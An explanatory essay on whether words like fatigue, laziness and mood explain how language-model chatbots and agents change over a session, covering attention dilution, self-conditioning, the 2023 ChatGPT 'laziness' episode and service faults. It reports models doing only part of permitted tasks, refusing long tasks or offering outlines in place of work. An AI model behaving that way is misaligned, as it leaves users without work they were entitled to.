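# Fatigue, boredom, mood: when psychological terms help or mislead in explaining how language models change during a session

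## What changes during a session, and how to test a psychological explanation

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies use such models to build chatbots and agents, which are systems that can read files, run commands and work through a task in many steps. Over a long conversation or task, chatbots and agents often change: they drop instructions they followed at the start, repeat mistakes, cut corners, or adopt the user's tone. Many users explain these changes in psychological terms such as fatigue, boredom, laziness, anxiety or mood. Researchers more often explain them by how a model processes a long text. The two kinds of explanation sometimes describe the same facts in different words, but when they predict different behavior, an experiment can test which is right.

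A programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a large codebase. The agent works well for an hour, then loses track of an earlier decision and proposes a fix the programmer has already rejected. The programmer says the agent is tired, opens a new session, and finds that it works as well as it did at the start. A similar story opens JS Mastery's *Your AI coding agent isn't getting dumber*, a blog post from a seller of programming courses. The post says most people think the model is getting tired, though no survey backs that up. The decline itself is not in doubt. *Best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, starts from the fact that its Claude models perform worse as a session fills up, and may start "forgetting" earlier instructions or making more mistakes.

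Whether "tired" explains any of this depends on what calling the agent tired implies about it. To see that, we need to know what can change in the agent over an hour and what can't.

### What stays fixed and what changes

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It takes the text so far and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the example of the prompt "Twinkle twinkle", which a model will most likely continue with "little star". To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text.

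A language model's weights, a very large set of numbers, determine how likely it is to produce each possible continuation of a text. The developer sets the weights in training, first on an enormous body of text and then in post-training, where the developer rewards or demonstrates the conduct it wants. Post-training turns a model that continues text of any kind into one that answers like a helpful assistant. That assistant is a persona, the character whose words the model produces.

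After release, a model's weights don't change until the developer ships a new version. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) points out that an agent that resolves a difficult request today must therefore start from scratch when the same request comes back tomorrow. In the paper's experiment, an agent attempted 97 simulated banking tasks four times each. Without a memory store, its success rate stayed flat over the four rounds, as the design guarantees. A human clerk would have learned something from those 388 conversations and would probably have become tired.

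Some research methods do change a model's weights during use. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, presents one that updates a small part of them. But the agent in the example, like the assistants people usually complain about, runs on fixed weights.

The context does change during a session. It is all the text the model can read when it produces the next token, and its maximum size is the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* says that this now reaches a million tokens on some models. The context grows with each message and reply, each file the agent opens, and the output of each command it runs, and a single debugging session can use up tens of thousands of tokens. The context also includes text that the user never sees, such as the developer's standing instructions.

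The context may also be missing parts of the session. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages to make room for new ones, and many agents use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. An agent that seems to have forgotten a rule may no longer have that rule in its context. This is probably worth checking before turning to a psychological explanation.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, put the whole situation in one expression, $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$: the model's behavior, $\pi$, given weights $\theta$ and context $c$. With $\theta$ fixed, anything that changes during a session has to come in through $c$. The expression has no third term for hours worked. The same context yields the same probabilities whether it took an hour to accumulate or someone pasted it in a second ago. (Individual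 answers still vary, because the program usually picks tokens partly at random. Companies can also alter the surrounding software or swap in another model, but then it wasn't the session that changed the behavior.)

Two routes from context to behavior matter most here. One is attention. When the model computes the next token, each token in the context contributes to the result, and the attention weight is the size of its share. The model gives every token $j$ a score $s_j$ and converts the scores into shares by

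$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

so the shares always add up to 1. If all scores were equal, a 50-token instruction would receive 5% of the total in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.05% in a context of 100,000. Real scores are far from equal, and a model can learn to score instructions highly, so the actual loss may be much smaller. Still, the pressure is there, and its name is attention dilution. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, kept a question and its evidence constant and varied the amount of neutral filler around them. With inputs of 1,446 tokens, attention to the opening prompt was close to zero throughout; with 192 tokens it stayed substantially higher. These were small models, and 1,446 tokens is tiny by current standards, so the numbers don't carry over to a modern agent. Where a passage stands in the context matters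 as well as how much surrounds it, and that is a position effect.

The other route is in-context learning, in which the model picks up a pattern from the context and continues it without any change to its weights. If the context contains three questions with rhymed answers, the fourth answer will probably rhyme. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues point out in *Machine Psychology* (2024) that developers did not explicitly train for this ability. It arose from the architecture, the data and the training signal. The pattern can also come from the model's own earlier output. If that output contains mistakes, further mistakes become more likely, an effect called self-conditioning.

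An experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues shows how much context alone can change a model's behavior. They gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, transcripts of its earlier attempts at related tasks and left its weights frozen. Over 109 tasks in four environments, the best policy for choosing transcripts raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%. But the agents with transcripts also often skipped inspecting and verifying the task at hand. A supervisor who saw only the skipped checks might call them careless or bored. Yet every attempt began in a fresh copy of the environment, and only text carried over from earlier attempts.

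### What the words mean in people

Mental fatigue, in the definition used by *The effects of intrinsic motivation on mental fatigue*, is both a feeling and a bodily condition that follows a long spell of demanding mental work. Performance typically declines, and the tired person looks for something more rewarding to do. The everyday prediction is that fatigue grows with time on task and lifts with rest, and this is roughly right. In *The Effects of Time on Task in Response Selection*, participants' fatigue ratings climbed during each block of work and went almost all the way back down after each break. (Their motivation behaved differently and kept falling from block to block.)

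Recovery from mental fatigue can be slow. In *Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control*, participants did 32 minutes of demanding work and still felt more tired 20 minutes after finishing than they had at the start. Fatigue may also depend on effort rather than elapsed time. In *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions*, participants did effortful trials interspersed with rest trials of the same duration, and only the effortful trials raised their fatigue.

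According to *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders*, boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting to do something meaningful and feeling unable to, and it works as a signal to turn to something else. It should therefore depend more on what the task is like than on how much of it a person has done, and a better task should relieve it quickly. *Operational drift* describes boredom as a lapse in motivation and fatigue as a limit on what a person can do. If so, a good enough reason to make an effort should revive a bored worker more readily than an exhausted one.

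An emotion is a short reaction to an identifiable event, whereas a mood lasts longer, is more diffuse, and lacks a clear single cause. Lane (2026), in *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion*, considers duration and cause the most reliable ways to tell them apart. A mood should outlast whatever set it off and affect unrelated matters. For example, *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions* notes that people are more inclined to buy lottery tickets when the weather is nice or their team has won. In a laboratory experiment described in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, participants won or lost a fairly large sum on a wheel of fortune. Among the less emotionally stable participants, a win made later, separate rewards count for more in their choices, and a loss made them count for less.

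*Clinical features and genetic mechanisms of anxiety, fear, and avoidance* distinguishes anxiety, which anticipates a possible danger, from fear, which responds to one already present. Anxiety should build while a bad event is possible but uncertain, and it should lead to avoidance even when that means giving something up. Holley, Varga and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *Temporal Dynamics of Uncertainty Cause Anxiety and Avoidance*. They manipulated how people's expectation of a threat developed over time, and as the threat seemed more imminent, people reported more fear and anxiety and gave up rewards to avoid it.

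### Three questions for a psychological explanation

The definitions make the folk terms testable, at least in principle. Hagendorff and colleagues take the logic of such a test from experimental psychology: if the system has property X, we should see behavior Y, and otherwise behavior Z. It is hard to find controls that rule out other causes of Y. For changes within a session, applying this logic means answering three questions.

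1. Does the term make a discriminating prediction, one that the rival explanation does not also make?
2. Has anyone tested that prediction, and did it hold?
3. Did the remedy that the term suggests work?

Many technical uses of these words already fail on discriminating prediction. Marwah and colleagues define "cognitive fatigue" through three measurements taken at each token: how much attention still goes to the prompt (A), how far the model's internal state has drifted from where it stood at the end of the prompt (D), and whether the entropy of its next-token predictions, meaning how widely they spread, has left a healthy range (E). After rescaling each so that higher is worse, they add them up:

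$$FI = 0.40\,A + 0.35\,E + 0.25\,D$$

In tests of nine models, this Fatigue Index forecast task failures very well (0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), which makes it useful for monitoring. But its predictions all come from the measurements and would be the same without the word "fatigue". The word is also only a label in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), where it names the decline in accuracy as an answer gets longer. GPT-4o mini, for example, keeps 95% of its word replacements right over about 3,300 words. Similarly, *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) uses "aging" for the deterioration of an agent's stored memory across sessions, while the weights stay frozen. Such labels are fine as names for these declines, but they don't explain them, and a reader who takes them for explanations will expect things that nobody has shown, such as recovery after a rest.

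Psychologists have the same problem when they study people. *Operational drift* argues that much research on how nature restores tired minds never establishes that the participants were tired. Only 29% of the studies in one meta-analysis explicitly induced fatigue.

Asking a model whether it is tired is a poor test of fatigue. Hagendorff and colleagues advise against relying on such answers. Self-reports are of doubtful reliability even in humans, and in language models they change with the wording of the prompt. A model trained on many human complaints about tiredness can also produce similar ones when prompted.

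A wrong psychological term does practical damage when it leads to the wrong remedy. Lane argues that people who mistake a lasting low mood for a momentary reaction, or the reverse, may choose the wrong way of dealing with it. For language models, *Chatsparent* (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026) presents a demonstration that monitors the Fatigue Index and intervenes when it gets too high. One intervention repeats the original prompt, another periodically rebuilds the context from the prompt and the most recent text, and a third adjusts how randomly the program picks tokens. The fourth, called PAUSE, inserts a one-line focus check every 30 tokens, which gives the model more to process. None of these interventions is rest, and they came from thinking about attention and token probabilities rather than from the word "fatigue". On a single question put to one model, they lowered the average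 index from 0.36 to between 0.31 and 0.34. This is thin evidence that they lower the index, and it doesn't show whether the answers improved.

### A worked example: the fresh session

The agent recovered when the programmer opened a new session, but this doesn't show that it had been tired. We would expect it to recover whether it needed a rest or the new session helped by emptying the context. Anthropic advises clearing the context after two failed corrections and starting again with a better prompt. That may be excellent advice, but its success is not evidence of tiredness either.

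An experimenter can give a person a break without erasing their memory. *Short-term cognitive fatigue effect on auditory temporal order judgments* tested whether an earlier decline in performance was due to fatigue by lengthening the breaks and checking whether the decline went away. Starting a fresh session with a language model is a poor version of this test because it introduces a break and erases the model's memory of the session at the same time.

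But the effect of a pause is easy to separate from the effect of clearing the context. Claude Code saves its sessions, so the programmer could stop for the night and resume in the morning with the same context. If the agent were literally fatigued, it should perform better after the break. The expression $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$ implies that it should behave the same, because neither the weights $\theta$ nor the context $c$ has changed.

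The more informative test leaves out the pause and edits the history. Suppose the transcript runs to 60,000 tokens. The experimenter replaces the agent's mistakes and failed attempts with correct work of the same length, leaves everything else alone, and asks for the next step. If the agent recovers, it did so without a rest and without a shorter context, and the mistakes in the transcript were to blame. If it does as badly as before, self-conditioning is in trouble and the length of the context becomes the better suspect. (Researchers have run experiments of this kind on long tasks.)

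Even if nothing in a model wears out, there is one good argument for calling it "tired". The model learned from human writing, in which people who have worked for ten hours get sloppy, and it may now be continuing the text of a character who has worked that long. This hypothesis about the persona fits how a model works much better than literal fatigue does, and it can be tested. If it is right, adding one line saying that the agent is back from a long weekend should help, even with every error still in the context. Neither dilution nor self-conditioning gives any reason to expect that.

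| What the experimenter does | Literal fatigue | Errors in the context | Length of the context | A tired character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a new session | recovers | recovers | recovers | recovers |
| Resumes the same context next morning | recovers | no change | no change | no change |
| Corrects the errors, keeps the length | no change | recovers | no change | no change |
| Cuts irrelevant text, keeps the errors | no change | no change | recovers | no change |
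| Adds a line saying the agent has rested | no change | no change | no change | recovers |

Real results will be less clear-cut than those in the table, because several causes may each account for part of a decline. Fatigue that depends on effort is also harder to test for than fatigue that depends on time. If effort mattered, a transcript of hard debugging would leave an agent worse off than an equally long transcript of easy edits. But it isn't clear what would count as effort for a model, and hard debugging leaves more failed attempts in the transcript, which the experimenter would have to correct before comparing the two.

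### Prediction and experience

These experiments test what a term predicts, but they don't show whether a language model feels anything. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* distinguishes "cognitive fatigability" in people, a measured decline in performance over time, from the subjective feeling of fatigue. The participants who did 32 minutes of demanding work reported feeling tired, but their speed and accuracy did not decline. So an agent's performance, whether it declines or stays steady, would not show whether the agent feels tired or feels anything at all.

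Philosophers disagree about when mental words apply to machines, but one can use the words for prediction without settling that. Shanahan compares them to the remark that a mail server won't talk to the network, which he considers harmless shorthand because nobody goes on to tell the server to try harder. He admits that the case is less clear for language models, since telling one to "think step by step" can improve its reasoning. Advice meant for people sometimes works on language models, so "let it rest" is worth testing.

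## The claim that ChatGPT grew lazy in December

In late 2023, many users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, decided that it had become lazy. They described a change over weeks and across many sessions rather than within one. But people use the same words for both kinds of change, and in this case someone derived a prediction from the word "lazy" and tested it.

In one exchange that appears in TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*, ChatGPT replied that extracting all the products from a set of data would be lengthy, offered a file with a single entry as a template, and left the rest to the user. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, thought the complaints that ChatGPT had grown lazy might be true. According to CIO Dive, a trade news site, Mollick found that the model could still do tasks but pushed the work back to the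 user. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* places some of the refusals after Thanksgiving. On December 8 OpenAI acknowledged the feedback and said that it had not updated the model since November 11, that the change wasn't intentional, and that it was looking into a fix.

If the weights had stayed the same since November 11, a decline in December needed another explanation. The date changes every day, and many chatbots receive it in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. According to Science Times (2023), a ChatGPT user named Mike Swoopskee suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year. This became known as the winter break hypothesis. Like the "tired character" hypothesis, it holds that the model continues the text of a particular kind of person, in this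 case someone who works less at that time of year. If it is right, changing only the date in the system prompt to one in December should make the answers shorter.

### Lynch's test and the failure to reproduce it

Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, tested the prediction on GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model. Lynch repeatedly asked it to write the same machine learning code without libraries. One system prompt gave the month as May and the other as December. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the results on a blog. The 477 completions for May averaged 4,298 characters, and the 477 for December averaged 4,086. A t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation within each group, gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. If the month made no difference, a gap this large would turn up less than once in four million experiments.

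The gap is 212 characters, or about 5%. The p-value also lets us work out roughly how much the answers varied. With $n$ completions per month and a typical spread (standard deviation) of $s$ characters,

$$t = \frac{4298 - 4086}{s\sqrt{2/n}}$$

and a p-value of 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a $t$ of about 5.2, which gives $s \approx 630$. So the difference between the months was about a third of the ordinary variation between one answer and the next. If the lengths followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen December answer would still be longer than a randomly chosen May answer about 41% of the time.

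Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that answer lengths aren't normally distributed, so the t-test was invalid. Arawjo then ran a test suited to such data and found no difference, as van der Watt (2023) reported in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*

The first half of this objection is weak with 477 answers per month. A t-test needs the averages to be roughly normally distributed, and averages of many observations are, even when the observations themselves aren't. In a simulation in *p-Value Histograms*, the t-test went wrong on very skewed data with 3 observations per group and worked properly with 30. Skewed lengths might make Lynch's p-value somewhat inaccurate, but hardly enough to raise it from one in four million to one in twenty. A rank test, the usual substitute, isn't automatically safer in large samples. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric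 tests, and large studies*, simulated heavily skewed groups of 1,000 that had equal means and medians but differed by 10% in spread. The rank test reported a significant difference more than 90% of the time.

The failure to reproduce the result matters more, though how much depends on the number of completions. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a rerun with 80 completions per month that gave p ≈ 0.089. This is very weak evidence against the effect, because a real effect of the size Lynch found would reach significance only slightly more than half the time with so few completions. With 240 per month, it would reach significance about 95% of the time, so a failure would be strong evidence against it. CIO Dive reports that some other users also had trouble reproducing the result, but doesn't give their sample sizes. Lynch probably measured a real difference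 between two prompts on one task, but none of these reruns gives much reason to think it carries over to other prompts or tasks.

### Any two dates may differ

Lynch compared only two months, and almost any change to a system prompt changes what a model writes. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six open models, changing only the date, with no randomness in how tokens were picked. Between two plausible dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of test questions switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by a single day switched a median of 4.3%. Individual answers changed in length by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model, but these figures aren't directly comparable with Lynch's difference between two averages.

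None of that requires the model to associate December with idleness. To support the hypothesis, an experiment would have to include the other ten months and find that December stands out. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Dating the Model*. They gave nine models every date of 2024 and scored them on questions whose answers don't depend on the date. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions varied by up to 6%, but it didn't drift up or down over the year (the median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02). When they compared two models, a given date moved the accuracy of both in the same direction 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. In one of the models, rewording the system prompt in six ways caused as much variation in accuracy as changing the date did.

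This is good evidence that the date acts mostly as noise, but it doesn't quite refute the claim. A dip confined to December would barely affect a correlation over the whole year, although a strong dip common to many models should have raised the 51% somewhat. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured accuracy, not length or refusals, and didn't test GPT-4 Turbo.

### Five percent is the wrong size

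Even if Lynch's effect was entirely real, it couldn't account for the complaints. A difference of 212 characters is a few lines in a program of more than 4,000, but the person who got one product entry and a suggestion to fill in the others was missing nearly everything.

In Lynch's data, the model still did the task when told it was December, and its answers were nearly as long as in May. A few refusals don't explain the 5% drop in average length. If one December answer in twenty had come back almost empty, the average would have fallen by the same amount, but the December answers would have had a spread of more than 900 characters. That is too large to fit the spread of about 630 that the p-value implies for the two months together.

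The model itself is a more plausible cause. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on November 6, and Ximalaya Technology Team dates the complaints to that event. OpenAI made no update after November 11, but the new version could have been lazier from the start. The two explanations make different predictions about the following spring. The laziness should have faded after the holidays if the season caused it, but should have come and gone with model versions if the new version was the cause.

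The makers of Aider, a coding tool, had built a benchmark of 89 tasks in which the model must move a long piece of code from one place to another. It detects whether the model wrote the code out or put in a comment such as "include original method body". On January 25, 2024, OpenAI released a new GPT-4 Turbo meant to reduce "cases of 'laziness'" where the model doesn't complete a task, but gave no cause for the laziness in its announcement, *New embedding models and API updates* (2024). On February 4, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy", as Nagpaul (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* But Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* found the January model worse than the November one in the editing format that suited both models best, and better in an older format. The April version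 then scored 34%, which made it the laziest GPT-4 Turbo by a wide margin, according to Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024). The worst version therefore came out in spring, although a small seasonal effect could still exist.

### What "lazy" gets right and wrong

A lazy person could do the work but doesn't make the effort. Calling a model lazy therefore implies that it still has the ability and that better motivation should help.

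Calling a model "lazy" implies that it could have done the task, and that part of the claim holds up rather well. *LIFEBench* (2025), a test of whether models write answers of the length they're told to, describes "lazy generation strategies" in which a model, for reasons other than an inherent limitation, refuses a long task or gives a summary or outline instead. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, use "laziness" for cutting answers short or complying with only part of a request, and found it widespread on complex instructions two years after the ChatGPT episode. The label is useful because a developer who sees it knows not to assume that the task was too hard.

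The part about motivation did much worse. Users had been passing around prompts that offered the model a tip or claimed the user had no hands, and Semafor reported that the "no hands" line definitely worked. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* put this to the test with a prompt saying that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and feared truncated code. Scores went down, in both editing formats. (One user did get longer responses by promising a tip, according to CIO Dive, but a longer response isn't necessarily a finished task.)

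Changing the form of the answer worked. When Aider asked for edits as "unified diffs", a standard format that marks removed and added lines and that other programs can read, the November model's score rose from 20% to 61%, and the number of tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4. The post reporting these results suggests that a model writing for a program is less likely to leave the informal notes that people leave for one another. This is a guess based, like the winter break hypothesis, on the kinds of text the model has seen. The post also recommends having "empathy for GPT" when choosing a format, by imagining having to type the edits oneself. Picturing the model as a person therefore led to a good remedy here, although it had also led to a bad one.

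### Faults in the service

A user who finds a chatbot worse than last week usually can't see whether the company has changed the model, the software around it or its standing instructions. Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of such cases: *A postmortem of three recent issues*, on August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on March and April 2026. All six faults below began with a change Anthropic made to its service, and none developed because a session had run long.

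| Start | What users noticed | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2025 | Worse answers, persistently for some users | Some requests went to servers configured for a longer context window | Corrected routing from September 4 |
| August 25, 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | A server misconfiguration made improbable tokens probable | Change withdrawn September 2 |
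| August 25–26, 2025 | Erratic quality | A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most probable token | Change withdrawn September 4 and 12, then a more exact method |
| March 4, 2026 | Claude Code seemed "less intelligent" | Lower default for how much the model reasons before it answers | Default restored April 7 |
| March 26, 2026 | Claude seemed "forgetful and repetitive" | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Bug fixed April 10 |
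| April 16, 2026 | Worse code | A new instruction to keep replies short | Instruction removed April 20 |

Explaining the 2025 faults in terms of Claude's character would have distracted from their cause. One fault sent some requests to the wrong server. A user whose request went there was likely to have the next one sent there too, while a colleague noticed nothing, so the fault could easily pass for a bad mood. At the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to one model. Some users suspected a deliberate policy instead, and Anthropic answered that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The most useful complaints described the output. For example, Thai characters in an English answer suggest a fault in how tokens are chosen.

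"Less intelligent" was a roughly accurate description in March 2026, but "lazy" would have been closer, because the weights were the same and Anthropic had lowered a setting called effort. Users could raise it again, though most kept the default. Complaints about worse code did not indicate the cause of the April fault. Anthropic found it by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and measuring the effect of each. The brevity instruction caused a 3% drop on one evaluation.

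Even the effort setting could fail to explain a model's mistakes. bcherny, a Claude Code developer, investigated one user's complaint on the forum Hacker News and found that effort had been high on every request, but that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number. Sometimes there is no main cause. After users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was getting steadily worse, Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that the team had found no single large fault, only shifts in behavior and several smaller problems.

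"Forgetful" described the cause accurately. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the context so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic had meant to clear the older reasoning once, after an hour without activity, to save money when someone resumed an old session. The bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had acted as it did. The software update was the cause, but the symptoms appeared within a session, and only after a break. Anyone who tested for fatigue in those two weeks by leaving an agent overnight would have found that it performed worse afterwards, because the break had changed its context.

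## Instructions that fade and passages that are skipped: attention dilution and position effects

Users often say that a chatbot has stopped listening when it drops an instruction it followed ten minutes earlier. Said of a person, this would mean that they no longer take in the words and couldn't repeat them if asked. It would also suggest repeating the instruction, saying it more forcefully, or asking the person to say it back. Researchers instead explain a chatbot's lapses by how much other text competes with the instruction, where the instruction appears in the context, and how long the context is. These explanations are easy to confuse, but some experiments can distinguish them.

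### Instruction drift

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured instruction drift, their term for the gradual loss of an instruction over a conversation. They let two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy might be told to reply in French and the other to sound very happy. At each round, they replaced the partner's latest message with a test question, and a short program scored the answer, for example by estimating how likely it was to be French. Across 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, compliance fell significantly within eight rounds.

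The chatbot also gradually began following its partner's instruction, which it had never been given. "Stopped listening" describes the first result but not this one, which is ordinary in-context learning from the partner's messages.

LLaMA2 is old, but newer models have the same problem. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2026 work by Robinette and colleagues, who found that compliance falls as conversations get longer across several model architectures.

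### Why the share shrinks

Attention dilution could explain this drift. If all tokens have equal attention scores, an instruction of $P$ tokens in a context of $n$ tokens receives a share $\pi(n) = P/n$ of the attention weight. The share of a 200-token system prompt therefore falls from 20% at 1,000 tokens of context to 1% at 20,000, even though the full prompt is still in the context.

A model can compensate by giving the instruction higher scores. If every instruction token scores $b$ above the others, the share becomes

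$$\pi(n) = \frac{P e^{b}}{P e^{b} + n - P}$$

To keep the instruction's share of attention at 20% at 20,000 tokens, $b$ must be about 3.2, which gives each instruction token about 25 times the weight of an ordinary one. With the same $b$, the share falls to 2.4% at 200,000 tokens. A fixed preference for the instruction therefore only postpones the decline. To prevent it, the preference has to grow with the logarithm of the context length.

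Li and colleagues compared this picture with a real model, LLaMA2-7B, by adding up the attention weights on the system prompt as a conversation went on. Under uniform attention, the prompt's share would have fallen steadily with every token, whoever wrote it. Instead, it stayed nearly constant while the chatbot was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Their explanation is that the model's own text resembles what is already in the context, whereas a user's message brings in something new. They derive this from a simplified model of the network, and the measurements they plot come from a single attention head (one of many separate sets of attention weights) over 12 conversations. They report that drift and the loss of attention occurred together, but don't claim that one caused the other.

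They then tried forcing the model to attend more to the prompt. Their method, split-softmax, replaces the prompt's share of attention $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ lies between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest to match. With $k = 0.5$, for example, a share of 1% becomes 10%. This made the chatbot follow its instruction better but lowered its accuracy on an exam of general knowledge. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax generally did at least as well as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. It did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later on, when the problem it is meant to fix is larger.

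### How fast a prompt's influence fades

Attention weights show how much a model draws on a piece of text, but not whether the text makes any difference. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured that effect directly. The experiment gives a model two prompts, such as one in which it is raining in Paris and one in which it is snowing, and follows both with the same text. At each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. Since the later text is identical, any difference between its hidden states in the two runs must come from the prompts.

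The difference shrinks roughly as a power of the number of tokens $t$ since the prompt:

$$\delta(t) \propto t^{-\alpha}$$

Pure dilution under uniform attention would give $\alpha = 1$. Beyond the first layers, Xiang found $\alpha$ of about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and about 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones, whose weights are still random. Between token 16 and token 1,024, an exponent of 0.6 reduces the difference to 8% of its earlier size. An exponent of 0.35 leaves 23%, and pure dilution would leave less than 2%.

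The prompt's influence fades more slowly than pure dilution implies because a late token can draw on the prompt directly or on intermediate tokens that already carry information from it. Xiang calls the second path relay. In an untrained model with 160 million parameters, relay carried 73% to 97% of the remaining difference in all layers after the first, and it barely weakened with distance. Within the first billion or so training tokens, relay began to lose some of the prompt's influence along the way. As a result, the prompt's influence fades faster in a trained model than in an untrained one.

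This is hard to explain as a listener losing concentration, because the untrained network has nothing to concentrate with and yet retains more. The kind of difference between the prompts also mattered little in some comparisons. In the last layer measured, the difference between two unrelated sentences started out larger than the difference made by changing one word, but it faded at about the same proportional rate (0.70 against 0.69). Differences between paraphrases faded somewhat more slowly.

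The later text did matter in trained models. When Xiang shuffled the sentences in that text, the deep layers lost the prompt more slowly. Xiang suggests, but has not tested, that coherent text gives the model relevant recent material that displaces the prompt. If this is right, the prompt is replaced by material that is more useful for predicting the next word, which is what training rewards.

### Cancelling the dilution

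Xiang also tested this explanation with an intervention. If the prompt's influence fades because its share of attention shrinks, then raising the prompt's attention scores by the logarithm of the context length should stop the fading. As a placebo, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. The table gives results for the trained 160-million-parameter model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so higher values are worse.

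| Boost | Exponent in the last layer measured | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | none |
| Prompt, half strength | 0.48 | +2.6% |
| Prompt, full strength | 0.25 | +16.1% |
| Placebo, full strength | 0.53 | +10.3% |
| Prompt, adjusted for each attention head | −0.01 | +140% or more |

In the untrained model, where attention is almost uniform, the full boost lowered the exponent from 0.35 to 0.06. This is strong evidence, because the boost there exactly cancels the loss the formula predicts. The result for the trained model is harder to interpret. A large enough boost to the prompt would probably offset a loss of influence from any cause, much as opening a new session would help both a tired agent and a confused one. Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these networks. The placebo result supports this, since boosting arbitrary text doesn't work nearly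 as well.

The theorem in the paper's title shows that the difference between the two runs eventually shrinks at least about as fast as $1/t$, up to powers of a logarithm. But the constant in the bound is enormous for trained models, because some tokens get vastly higher scores than others. For a prompt of about 30 tokens, the bound would be informative only for contexts well beyond several hundred million tokens. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7. Xiang measured these on models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, over at most 2,048 tokens, and none of the models had gone through post-training. The system prompt's influence may fade more slowly in a model trained to obey it.

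The tests of behavior matter more to a user whose chatbot doesn't follow instructions. Xiang told a small chat model to answer only in French and let it write 2,048 tokens. A half-strength boost raised the share of answers entirely in French from 31% to 94%. In a somewhat larger model, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, and a constant boost with the same average strength did equally well. Results were similar in eight-turn conversations with an English-speaking user. Without a boost, 78% of conversations stayed in French throughout, compared with 84% and 91% for boosts that grew with length and 84% and 88% for constant ones.

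If the growing context were the main reason for these lapses, the boost that grows with it should have worked best. It showed no clear advantage, but with only 32 conversations per condition and short contexts, the tests could easily have missed a modest one. They show only that more weight on the instruction helps. As a side effect, the boost also raised the share of long single answers that began discussing the instruction itself in their second half, from 19% to at least 56%.

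Xiang's results also suggest why some instructions last much longer than others. When the models wrote freely, after 512 tokens a simple classifier could no longer tell from the text which of two similar prompts had started it, but it could still usually tell the prompt's language. The language survived because each new French sentence follows other French sentences. Earlier text similarly reinforces a rule that leaves visible traces in every reply, but not a rule about something that comes up once an hour.

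### "Attention" is a psychological word too

Researchers who reject the phrase "stopped listening" usually say instead that the model no longer "pays attention" to its instructions. This is more technical in one sense, since attention weights are numbers researchers can look up. But in everyday use, "attention" suggests that whatever gets the most of it has the most influence, and Xiang found that attention weights are a poor guide to influence.

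In the 160-million-parameter model, attention to the prompt predicted how fast the prompt's influence faded, but only for a short period early in training. Before that, the attention weights did not capture prompt information relayed through other tokens. Later, attention sinks distorted the weights. A sink is a token, usually the first in the context, that receives a large share of the attention but carries almost no information. A system prompt that contains a sink can therefore appear to receive plenty of attention while its content has little effect. In other work, the attention component of the Fatigue Index performed weakly, and attention to a message did not predict the message's effect.

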